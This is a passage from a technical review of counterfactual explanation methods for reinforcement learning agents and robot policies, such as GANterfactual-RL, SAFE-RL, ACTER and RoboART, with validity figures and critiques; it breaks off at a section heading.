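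Another Seaquest frame contains two submarines, although no frame in the training data does. This probably happened because the 16-number code still encoded the submarine's original position while the new probabilities implied a different one, and G drew both. Shots also vanish from some Space Invaders frames despite the correction for small objects. Saulières reproduces a worse case from Ms Pacman, in which the target action was to move left and the method drew a maze without Ms Pacman. A person can't sensibly say whether such a change should have mattered, because the situation could not occur in the game.

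Many target actions produced no visible change, so when choosing examples to show people, Olson and colleagues picked the target action that required the largest move in the compressed space. This makes the pictures more informative, but viewers saw the agent's more distant alternatives rather than the action it came closest to taking.

The alternatives available at the time also had problems. The Contrastive Explanation Method, which was not designed for games, either returned the original frame or covered it with specks like television snow. Retrieving the most similar recorded frame in which the agent took a different action always gives a real frame, but even among 25 million frames there was often no close match. Some retrieved frames had many aliens added or removed, or came from after the game had restarted.

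### Treating actions as image domains

Huber, Demmler and colleagues, including Olson, proposed a simpler method in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023). It builds on image-to-image translation, in which a network learns, for example, to turn horses into zebras without changing the field behind them. For a game, all frames on which the agent moves left form one domain, those on which it moves right form another, and so on. A counterfactual state is a frame translated from the domain of the original action into that of the target action.

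Their method uses StarGAN, a network that can translate between many domains with a single generator, G(s, a′). Its training combines three kinds of loss:

- The adversarial loss trains a discriminator to tell real frames from generated ones, and trains the generator to make this difficult.
- The classification loss trains the discriminator to predict the agent's action a from a real frame, by minimising −log D_cls(a | s). It also trains the generator to produce frames for which the discriminator predicts the target action, by minimising −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)).
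- The reconstruction loss, ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁, translates the frame to the target action and back again, and penalises any difference from the original. If the generator rearranged the maze on the way out, it would have trouble restoring it on the way back.

The classification loss has a weight of 1 and the reconstruction loss a weight of 10. The program makes a counterfactual by running the generator once, which takes about a hundredth of a second.

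This training needs only recorded frames and actions, so it works for any policy, including one whose internal layers are inaccessible. However, the discriminator only approximates the agent. A frame that the discriminator classifies under the intended action may not lead the agent to take that action, especially if the approximation is poor.

The recorded data also need preparation. An agent's play contains long runs of nearly identical frames, repeats the same few routes and uses some actions much more than others. Like Olson and colleagues, Huber and colleagues let the agent act at random about one time in five, but they discarded the frames on which it did so because the agent had not chosen those actions. They then removed duplicates and enough frames with the more common actions to match the frequency of the rarer ones. For one Ms Pacman agent, this reduced 400,000 frames to 40,580.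 They also left out the mirror images that are normally added when training on photographs of faces, since the agent might turn the other way in a mirrored maze.

When Huber and colleagues skipped the preparation for one agent, validity fell from 59% to 45%, and the share of pixel values that the generator left unchanged fell from 73% to 50%.

### How often the frames change the action

Huber and colleagues compared the two methods on five agents. Three played Ms Pacman with different rewards. The "blue-ghost" agent used the game's normal scoring, which gives the most points for eating ghosts that have turned blue. The "power-pill" agent earned points only for eating power pills, and the "fear-ghost" agent earned one point for every step it survived. The other two were Space Invaders agents from Olson and colleagues. One was normal, and the other was flawed because its own ship was hidden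 from its input.

| Agent | Validity: GANterfactual-RL | Validity: Olson and colleagues | Values unchanged: GANterfactual-RL | Values unchanged: Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman, blue-ghost | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Ms Pacman, power-pill | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Ms Pacman, fear-ghost | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

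A validity of 18% means that the agent takes the action given in the explanation in only about two in ten of the frames. A viewer who believed the other eight would be wrong about the agent. Choosing actions at random would match the target action 20% of the time in Ms Pacman, which has five actions in this version, and about 17% of the time in Space Invaders, which has six. The older method did about as well as chance for four of the five agents.

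Huber and colleagues attribute this to the missing link between the finished frame and the action, since all the losses involving the action apply to internal codes. They suggest that such frames could still help people recognise the flawed agent, because the method is good at preserving whatever is unrelated to the action. The ship that this agent can't see therefore never moves, and a viewer who compares several frames may notice. GANterfactual-RL doesn't move the ship either. Leaving the ship in place is useful for finding out what an agent ignores, but less useful for a counterfactual query, which assumes that the change affected the decision.

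GANterfactual-RL is clearly better, but three to five of every ten of its frames still fail. A program could run the agent on each frame and discard the failures before anyone sees them. Some situations might then have no explanation, and the GANterfactual-RL paper doesn't examine whether those are the situations where a person would most want one.

The test is also flawed because it removes motion. The agents choose actions from the last four frames, which show where the ghosts and bullets are heading, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one frame. Huber and colleagues tested it by copying that frame four times, so nothing appeared to move. An agent might act differently on a frozen scene even without an edit, so some frames may have counted as valid or invalid because of the missing motion. The published figures do not separate this effect from the effect of the edit.

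The difficulty also affects training, because the discriminator learns to predict the agent's action from a single frame, although the agent used four frames to choose it. If a ghost is two squares away, the right move may depend on whether it is approaching, which a single frame can't show.

### Confining changes to what the policy attends to

In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) addressed the missing motion by generating all four greyscale frames, plus a colour version of the latest one for people to view. They also tried to keep the generator from changing irrelevant parts of the scene. Their program first computes a saliency map m for the policy, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, then gives the generator this map, the frames and the target action.

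Two of SAFE-RL's losses use the saliency map. The "fuse" loss, ‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁, weights the change at each pixel by how unimportant that pixel is, which penalizes changes outside the salient regions. The prediction loss makes the generator predict the saliency map of the new frames, which stops it from copying the old one. SAFE-RL takes its classification loss, −log π(a′ | s′), from the policy itself rather than from an imitation of it. This ties the generated frames directly to the policy's decision, but requires access to the network's weights.

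Samadi and colleagues tested these losses separately and together on a simulated highway, where the policy controls a car among other traffic. With neither loss, validity was 77% and the generator changed 78% of the pixels. The fuse loss alone reduced the changed pixels to 55% but raised validity only to 81%. The prediction loss alone raised validity to 95%, but the generator still changed 77% of the pixels. With both losses, validity reached 100% and the generator changed 58% of the pixels.

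They then compared SAFE-RL with the two earlier methods in five environments. In each environment, they trained three agents, each with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the table gives the range of validity across the three.

| Environment | Olson and colleagues | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 81–100% | 74–78% | 99–100% |
| Roundabout | Training failed | 28–82% | 60–100% |
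| Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
| Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
| Ms Pacman | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |

The oldest method has the highest validity in Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, although Huber and colleagues had found its validity in those games to be at most 28%. The agents and settings differed, but the more important reason for the higher score is probably that the method no longer explained individual frames. Samadi and colleagues report that it overfitted and kept producing the same scenes. A generator that memorised one suitable scene for each action would have perfect validity without explaining the frame in question. In Ms Pacman, the method changed at least 90% of the pixels, compared with 56% to 57% for SAFE-RL.

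SAFE-RL's results in these two games are much weaker than on the road, and about half of its frames fail. Even on the highway it changed about half of the pixels, although adding one or two cars should change only a small part of the picture. Many of these changes are probably too slight to see. But the generator trains directly against the policy, so some of them could be adversarial perturbations that help change the action while the viewer notices only the new car. Samadi and colleagues don't test for this.

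SAFE-RL makes more sensible visible changes than the earlier methods. In one highway scene, it added a car ahead of the agent so that the agent would move into the right-hand lane, while GANterfactual-RL moved a car off the road. In Pong, SAFE-RL drew a new ball closer to the agent's paddle. For the same frame, Olson and colleagues' method drew two paddles, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1.

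In another scene, the agent was accelerating, and SAFE-RL generated a counterfactual for each of the other four actions. It blocked the lanes ahead and to the right to make the agent move left, and put cars in every lane to make the agent slow down. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the policy is rational. One scene is weak evidence for that, and the counterfactuals may look sensible partly because the generator was trained on thousands of frames and has learned where cars usually are when the agent brakes.

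The saliency map limits what the method can reveal. If the map misses a feature that influences the policy, the fuse loss discourages the generator from changing that feature, and a person checking for faults will probably not see its influence. Olson and colleagues had avoided relying on saliency maps partly because Atrey and colleagues found in 2020 that saliency maps alone can lead people to wrong conclusions about a game-playing agent.

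A simpler method is to delete the salient region and see what the policy does. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) does this for Super Mario Bros. In one frame, removing a brick in Mario's way made the agent stop jumping to the right, whereas removing the ground behind him had no effect. The second test is a useful control because it shows that the agent doesn't react to every deletion. But deletion can only test the effect of things already in the frame, and the person can't choose the target action.

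### Predicting what the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) generates counterfactual states with a reverse world model instead of searching for a small change. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The reverse model takes an action and the state that followed it, and predicts the state that came before. Singh and colleagues train it on the agent's own recorded experience, played backwards. When a user asks why the agent didn't take a certain action, the ordinary model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model works back from there to the state in which the agent would have been expected to take it.

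The researchers tested this in a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Agents made coffee from odd ingredients such as lava, and each agent trained in a world that never changed. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed. The reverse model drew the scene the agent had expected, with the object in its usual place, which helped people identify what had changed.

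These conditions suit the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately made the agents brittle, and the right answer was always the one world that the agent had trained in. In a more varied game, many states could precede the same action, and the training does not favour the one closest to the current state. The reverse model also learns which states preceded an action while the agent was still training and exploring, so the finished policy might act differently in the state that the model generates. Singh and colleagues report no validity figures that would show whether it does.

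They have in mind a user who adapts to the policy instead of correcting it. In their example, a warehouse robot ignores a pallet because of its colour, and a user who learns this could supply one in the colour the robot expects. That would help someone who can't retrain the robot, but the fault remains, so the user has to work around it every time.

### Few methods and simple environments

In a survey of work up to 2024, Saulières found only five papers that explain an action with a counterfactual state. Three of them present the methods of Olson, Huber and Samadi and their colleagues. The fourth method makes changes that its designers defined in advance, and the fifth searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the new state. The first three all rely on adversarial training, not on the diffusion models now usual for image classifiers.

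Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) state in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games. The roads in SAFE-RL are a partial exception, but they are still a basic simulation in which the cars are coloured boxes.

Gajcin and colleagues used a task closer to a practical one, a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The policy decides how many bikes to move between five docking stations, using 38 numbers that describe things like the weather and the bikes at each station. The researchers adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with these numbers instead of images and applied it to 100 decisions, finding a counterfactual for 99% of them. This test was easier than the ones in the games because any different action counted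 as a success.

Only 82% of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals were plausible, even by basic criteria such as a station not holding more bikes than it has room for. They also changed 69% of the features on average, so a person asked whether the change should have mattered would have to consider about 26 numbers at once. Three other methods in the comparison, which look only for states that the agent could reach through its actions, always met the plausibility criteria. They took between 35 seconds and just over three minutes to produce each explanation, while GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training but then took less than a millisecond per explanation.

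## Counterfactual sequences of actions

A counterfactual state shows what an agent would have done in a different situation, but not how that situation could have come about. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits another vehicle. In one altered frame the car is one lane further left, in another it is one lane further right, and it avoids the crash in both. But a third vehicle was in the way on the left, so the car could only have moved right. The two frames don't show this because it depends on what happened before them.

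A single frame can also miss a reason that lies in the future, as with the agent that was heading for the blue lock. In their earlier review, Gajcin and Dusparic therefore want counterfactuals for policies to change other things besides the agent's observations. An explanation could change the agent's goal. For example, a self-driving taxi would have taken the shorter route if it hadn't been on its way to collect someone else. An explanation could also change the agent's preference for speed over safety, or an outside event such as a blocked road. It could explain a plan or a whole policy instead of one action.

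### Reachability, fidelity and certainty

The review also argues that the usual properties of counterfactuals need new definitions. Proximity should include distance in time, and sparsity should reflect that some changes cost more than others. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, turned part of this into formulas. Their method looks for a sequence of actions A that leads from the current state x to a state x′ where the policy takes the target action a′. It scores each sequence on three properties, and lower is better for all of them:

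- Reachability is the number of actions in A.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the policy itself would choose all the actions in A. If it would choose each of three actions with a probability of 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49.
- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the policy takes a′ at the end of the sequence, given that chance events may change the situation on the way.

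RACCER searches a tree of possible sequences for the lowest weighted sum, and keeps only states in which the policy takes a′. It measures how hard a state is to reach by the number of steps, which is crude even for the game that Gajcin and Dusparic used. In that game, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid has to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. Chopping down a wall carries a larger penalty than chopping down a tree, but RACCER counts each as one step.

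They compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, the image-translation method from the previous section, on 500 cases from this game. GANterfactual-RL always produced a counterfactual, but only 58% were valid and 76% obeyed the rules of the game. Its average reachability score was 0.98, where 1 means the search never found the state, so the agent could rarely have reached these states within the limits of the search. RACCER's counterfactuals were all valid and obeyed the rules, but it found one in only 75% of cases. In 80 of the 123 failures, a well-trained agent would never take the target action, such as moving left when the dragon is in the rightmost column.

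RACCER searches forward from the current state, which suits someone who wants to know what to do next. Explaining a failure requires searching backward. The bike-sharing study by Gajcin and colleagues includes a variant, RACCER-Rewind, that returns to an earlier state and changes the agent's past actions until they lead to a different decision.

### One failure explained in two ways

Suppose a robot in a row of five squares has to get from square 1 to an exit on square 5. A gate closes after five moves. A harmless red mat covers square 3, but red squares were dangerous in training, so the policy steers the robot around the mat and the robot runs out of time.

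| Move | Recorded run | Run with one action changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, to square 2 | Right, to square 2 |
| 2 | Up, to the row above | **Right, onto the mat** |
| 3 | Right | Right, to square 4 |
| 4 | Right | Right, to the exit |
| 5 | Down, to square 4 | Not needed |

A counterfactual state for the second move shows the same grid with a blue mat instead of a red one. In that state, the policy would have moved right. The owner can answer that the colour should not matter. A program could then apply that answer to red mats anywhere by training the policy to treat them like blue ones.

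The counterfactual sequence shows that moving right at the second step would have been enough. The owner can confirm that the robot should have done this, which gives the program a demonstration for one situation. But the sequence doesn't show why the robot went up. The owner might think it was unaware of the gate, and the retrained policy might move right from square 2 but still avoid red mats everywhere else.

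Replaying the counterfactual sequence shows that the robot can cross the mat and reach the exit in time, which the counterfactual state alone does not show. If red mats were slippery, the counterfactual state would look the same, and an owner who called the colour irrelevant would make the robot perform worse.

### Changing at most k actions

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, ask how much better a recorded episode could have gone if at most k actions had been different, and maximise the expected total reward under that limit.

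Working out what would have happened under a different action is difficult because chance also affected the recorded episode. To hold chance fixed, the method assumes that the next state is the one with the highest value of log P(s) + U(s), where P(s) is the probability of state s after the chosen action and U(s) is a random number that represents luck. The program infers which values of U fit what happened, keeps them, and changes the action.

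Suppose a patient felt better after a therapy session on a theme that helps 30% of patients, leaves 50% unchanged and makes 20% worse. For another theme, the figures are 40%, 50% and 10%. Switching to that theme raises the score for "better", lowers the score for "worse" and keeps the score for "unchanged" the same. Since "better" already had the highest score, by this calculation the patient would certainly have improved with the other theme too, even though it helps only 40% of patients. This result follows from the assumption about luck, and other causal models that fit the same probabilities give different answers.

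The program then works backwards from the end of the episode. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes left. At each step the program compares two options:

- Keep the recorded action a, which gives R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·h(s′, r − 1, c).
- Use the best other action b, which gives R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b)·h(s′, r − 1, c − 1).

R is the immediate reward, the sums run over all possible next states s′, and P is the probability after the program accounts for luck. The larger value becomes h(s, r, c).

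Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to records of 73 people who had cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each had 10 to 20 weekly sessions, and the therapist chose one of 11 themes for each session. Changing the themes of up to three sessions improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient it improved by 9.5%, mainly by replacing sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, around the time the depression began to worsen. A psychologist from the original trial found this sensible, because questioning negative thoughts is hard when symptoms are severe.

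These are claims about the world, so nobody can check them by rerunning a model. The estimates also come from the same 73 patients, and therapists may have chosen themes for reasons that a five-level severity score doesn't capture.

Counting changed actions makes little sense when an action is a quantity, such as a dose of insulin. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two sequences by adding up |a − a′| / (|a| + δ) over all steps, where a is the recorded action, a′ is the new one and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.02 to 0.03 units counts as about 0.5, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as about 0.05. They train a new policy to maximise the return minus a multiple of this distance, and run it from the same starting state. In their example,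 an hour of simulated diabetes treatment had a return of 12.8. The best alternative reached 13.7 while still following a rule of injecting 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL.

Dong and colleagues use no causal model, so random events in the new run can differ from those in the original. In a simulated moon landing, their method found a better run for 81% of the test episodes, but running the original policy again did so for 61%. A higher return is therefore weak evidence that the changed actions caused the improvement.

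### Searching for ways to avoid a failure

A simulator removes much of this uncertainty because it can replay an episode with the same random events. ACTER takes the last few actions before a failure and searches for similar sequences that avoid the failure in the replay. Among these, it favors sequences that make few, small changes close to the failure and have a high chance of success when the random events are different.

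These aims conflict, and ACTER keeps them separate rather than combining them into a single score. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, which starts with slightly altered copies of the failed sequence, then repeatedly recombines and mutates them. The algorithm favours sequences that no other sequence beats on every aim. The user gets several options, such as slowing down or changing lanes.

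Gajcin and Dusparic ran a driving policy for 1,000 episodes on a simulated highway and recorded 247 crashes. Their method, ACTER, found ways to avoid 89% of the crashes by changing some of the last five actions before each one. The best of five simpler methods, which changed one action at a moment when the policy was uncertain, did so for 53%. In a second simulation, where the agent had to grow a tomato plant, ACTER found ways to avoid all 62 failures, compared with 92% for the best alternative.

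ACTER had more freedom in this comparison because the simpler methods could change only one action. It changed an average of 1.5 out of 5 actions on the highway and about 4 out of 10 on the farm. Its highway sequences avoided a crash in 85% of replays with different random events. On the farm, the published figure is 0% for every method that found a solution, so watering that saved the plant in the recorded weather did not save it in the replays with different weather.

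A user could choose the option that shows how they would like the car to drive, and a program could train the policy towards that choice. The user still wouldn't learn what in the scene led the policy to crash. A later section covers a study in which Gajcin and Dusparic tested whether such sequences help people diagnose failures.

### Changing the whole policy

CounterPol, from Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, looks for the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen average return, higher or lower. Starting from the original policy π₀, it searches for the policy π that minimises

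|J(π) − target| + w·KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where J(π) is the average return, w is a weight, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

Deshmukh and colleagues started with a policy that scored 368.2 in CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a cart. For target scores of 50, 250 and 450, CounterPol produced policies that scored 48.2, 245.5 and 453.5. In the moon-landing game, the original policy descended slowly, then fell quickly and landed near the right-hand flag. A version with a higher target score came down more evenly and landed between the flags. One with a lower target score fell freely and landed outside them.

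However, the search may not find the smallest change. Staying close to π₀ kept the policy from reaching its target, so CounterPol regularly replaces π₀ in the formula with the latest policy. It did this an average of 1,340 times when lowering the return from 368.2 to 250. Each stage stays close to the one before, but the final policy could be far from the original. Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that when the target is the highest possible return, this procedure is equivalent to a standard family of training methods, so the "explanation" is just a policy with more training.

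People could use CounterPol to choose between versions of a policy, and might notice that the better one lands further left. But they would have to work out for themselves which differences in behaviour caused the difference in return.

### The world the agent expected

The reverse world model from the previous section combines a sequence with a state, because it works back from the result of the user's preferred action to the scene the agent expected. Singh and colleagues tested its pictures on 70 people, who watched the coffee-making agents fail in the altered worlds. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and one group also saw a picture of what the agent had expected beside each snapshot. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of being right.

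| What had changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The pictures clearly helped, and people took no longer to answer. But the last kind of change is the most relevant to teaching, because the agent failed because of something unrelated to the task, and a user should answer that the difference should not matter. Even with the pictures, almost three-quarters of the participants failed to identify this kind of change.

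### Explaining a learned reward function

Sometimes the fault is in the reward function, which designers often train on people's demonstrations or preferences. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a method that shows the user two short trajectories that start in the same state, along with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the user may suspect that the function penalises swerving. This is a claim about a model, unlike the therapy example, so anyone with access to the function can test it on more trajectories.

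Their program searches for pairs of trajectories with a large difference in reward, while also favouring short and similar trajectories, important starting points, realistic behaviour and variety. They tested it in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. In place of human users, they trained a neural network on 800 pairs and measured how well it predicted the rewards of new trajectories. The correlation between its predictions and the true values was at most 0.60, though this was much better than when it was trained on randomly generated pairs.

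The network received 46 hand-designed features, and no user would study 800 pairs, so the result is weak evidence of what a person would learn from ten pairs. A user who spotted a mistake could say that the swerve deserved a higher reward, for example because it avoided a child. Such an answer corrects the reward function, as does labelling imagined trajectories with rewards, which a later section covers. However, the policy changes only after further training on the corrected rewards.

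## Editing what a robot sees

To show a robot's owner how the robot would have acted with a different mug, a program needs a picture in which only the mug has changed. A state editor makes such pictures by changing only one concept in the robot's observation, such as an object's colour or position. Peng and colleagues' framework assumes that a state editor is available, but a good one is hard to build for a robot that acts from camera images. Such robots often have several cameras, which must all show the same altered mug, and the mug has to stay altered while the robot moves.

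### Simulators and image editors

In a simulator, the mug's material is a setting that a program can change. The simulator then redraws the scene for every camera as the robot moves. It can also change properties that no camera shows, such as weight. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses simulation to find small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail at tasks such as grasping it, and tests on real robots confirmed that the failures carry over.

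But a simulator contains only what someone has built. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) points out that every laptop or knife needs a digital model, that soft objects and people are hard to simulate, and that making the pictures look like real camera images can take months.

The alternative is to edit real camera images with a generative model, usually a diffusion model like those that make counterfactuals for classifiers. Someone describes the change in words and the model redraws the image. This works for a wide range of objects, but an ordinary image editor has no explicit 3D model of the scene. If a program edits each camera's image separately, the new object's size or place in the scene may not match across views. *Pose6DAug* (2026) warns that policies learn less well from such images. It instead inserts a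 3D model of the new object and moves it with the robot's gripper.

According to *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026), video generators may distort robot arms, duplicate objects or invent structures, and a policy trained on their output may learn these errors as if they were correct.

An edited image also stays fixed while the robot moves. Suppose a program edits the first image of a recorded run to make a mug look like glass, and the policy now moves the robot left instead of right. The recording has no images of what the cameras would have seen after it moved left, so the edit shows that the first movement changes, but not whether the robot would have dropped the mug.

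### Predicting failures from edited images

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used edited images to predict which conditions would make a robot fail, without running it in those conditions. Red teaming means searching for a system's weaknesses. Their program, RoboART, tested policies for a robot arm that picks up blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit from a table with a pink background. The policies had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations and succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions.

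The researchers first chose 12 environmental factors that often cause trouble for such policies: three colours of lighting, three background colours, four added objects (two trash cans, a laptop and a candle), a person close to the table, and a different table height. For each factor, they wrote an instruction for the image editor Imagen 3. One instruction was to add a large black trash can at the edge of the mat and preserve every other detail.

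RoboART applies the instruction to the first image of a recorded run and generates four edited versions. A critic, the vision-language model Gemini Pro 1.5, compares them with the original and picks the one that best shows the requested change. If none does, RoboART discards the image. The researchers used 100 edited observations for each factor.

The next step measures how unfamiliar each edited observation is to the policy. The policy's network turns an observation o into a list of numbers, φ(o). RoboART compares this list with those for normal observations, using the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. The anomaly score s(o) is the average distance to the 5 or 10 nearest normal observations. An observation counts as an anomaly if its score is above a threshold τ, and the prediction for a factor is

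predicted success = 1 − (share of edited observations with s(o) > τ).

RoboART sets the threshold τ so that the formula predicts the correct success rate under normal conditions. For a policy that succeeds 65% of the time, about 35% of normal observations therefore count as anomalies. If 80 of the 100 observations with blue lighting were above the same threshold, RoboART would predict a success rate of 20%.

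Majumdar and colleagues then recreated all 12 conditions and ran two policies at least 20 times in each, for more than 500 trials. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between the predicted and real order of the factors were 0.8 and 0.7. These are good results, since a success rate measured over 20 trials can easily be off by 10 points. RoboART correctly predicted that a different table height would lower success far more than a person standing nearby would. In the real trials with one policy, the new height reduced success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

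However, RoboART measures how unfamiliar the edited scene is, not what the policy would do in it. A policy may act correctly on an unfamiliar image or fail on a familiar one. To test the unfamiliarity measure separately from the editing, Majumdar and colleagues replaced the edited images with real ones from the 12 conditions. The average errors were 20 and 21 points, no better than with edited images, although this test used only a fifth as many images. Better editing alone might therefore not improve the predictions much.

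The edits also gave trash cans inconsistent shapes in the overhead and wrist camera views, and changed the lighting without changing the shadows. RoboART can't predict the effect of changes that aren't visible, such as making an object heavier.

The predictions were still useful for deciding what to teach. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions: blue lighting, a different table height and a blue background. After further training, success in those conditions was two to seven times higher. It also rose under the other colours of light and background, and under normal conditions, so some of the gain may have come from having more data.

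RoboART ranks conditions without user input, and its ranking combines two kinds of failure. The robot should move exactly as before when the background changes colour, but reach further down when the table is lower. RoboART produces the same kind of number for failures in either case, and the policy can learn which response is right only from the new demonstrations.

### Letting the robot act in an edited scene

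The Gemini Robotics Team addressed two of RoboART's weaknesses, which were that its camera views didn't match each other and that it covered only a single moment. An image editor changes the picture from the overhead camera, and a version of the video model Veo 2 generates matching pictures for the other three cameras. The policy then chooses its movements, and another version of Veo 2 generates what the cameras would see as a result. This continues for eight seconds, and then a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

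The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, including trials with real copies of the edited scenes. For its strongest policy, the system correctly predicted that added soft toys would do the least harm, a new background would do more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would do the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it is based on only four kinds of change. The predicted success rates were also consistently too low.

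Unlike RoboART's numbers, the videos also show how the robot fails. In one edited scene, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana. In a significant portion of the failures with unfamiliar objects, the robot similarly went to a more familiar object instead.

### When the scene overrides the instruction

The robot in that video was running a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such models rely on the instruction. The researchers first removed the instructions from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. They then built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs the familiar scenes with different instructions that the robot could carry out there. They ran each of its 50 tasks 50 times.

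| Model | Familiar task, with instruction | Familiar task, no instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT almost always ignored the new instruction, probably because most scenes in its training data came with only one task, so the picture was enough to identify the task. In the one LIBERO suite where every task uses the same scene, no model succeeded more than about 10% of the time without instructions. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) similarly reports that OpenVLA-OFT, when given an empty instruction, lifted the object from its original task in 90% of runs.

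Fang and colleagues also edited the scenes to remove the object that the old task required. Across the three models, the share of runs in which the gripper touched the right object rose from 39% to 64%, and the success rate doubled from 20% to 40%. The old object had therefore been drawing the robot away from the one in the instruction.

Most counterfactual explanations would not reveal this fault, because they show changes that alter the decision, and here a change that should alter it has no effect. To find the fault, someone has to choose a change that should matter and check whether the robot responds.

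### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues' remedy works while the robot is running and leaves the original model as it is. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) computes two movements for the same image, one with the instruction (a_cond) and one without it (a_uncond), and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

With ω = 1, this gives the model's usual movement. Suppose the gripper would move 10 cm to the right, toward the familiar object, without an instruction, and 6 cm to the right and 2 cm forward with the instruction. With ω = 1.5, it moves 4 cm to the right and 3 cm forward. If ω is too large, the movements become inaccurate.

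The simplest version of CAG gets the second movement by running the same model without an instruction. A better version uses a separate model trained on images alone. With the separate model, π0.5's success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and it completed the old task in 36.2% of runs, down from 60.9%. CAG therefore prevented the wrong task much more often than it produced the right one. For OpenVLA-OFT, success on the new tasks rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

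On a real robot arm, CAG raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points, with 10 trials per instruction. Some learned habits persisted even with CAG. The model had trained on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration for each of the others. When instructed to pick up the left cup, it reached for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials without CAG and 7 of 10 with it. Adding one more demonstration of the left cup raised success from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10 without CAG, and from 3 in 10 to 8 in 10 with it.

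An instruction can pull the robot towards the wrong place, whereas CAG assumes that it pulls in the right direction but too weakly. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models in LIBERO scenes, asking for a different object than the one the scene was normally used for. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, reached for where the original task's object stood. But π0, a variant of it and usually π0.5 reached for where the requested object had stood during training, although it was now somewhere else. In these models, the instruction triggered a memorised location. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) likewise found that altered instructions can trigger other familiar behaviours that don't satisfy the request.

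In π0.5, an instruction influences the movement by two routes. One passes through the part of the network that processes the image and helps to locate the named object. The other goes directly to the part that generates movements. Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked each route in 200 runs in which they had moved the object:

| Version of π0.5 | Runs that reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29 |
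| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The model could find the object, but the direct route often still pulled the arm toward the old location. CAG strengthens both routes, so it may not help. The researchers instead strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one. In a larger test with moved objects, this raised the share of runs that reached the object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%.

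An owner who sees the arm reach for the wrong place can't tell which of these faults caused it. The answer "the old location should not matter" is right in both cases, but a program that responded by giving the instruction more weight could fix one fault and worsen the other.

### Training without a person's answers

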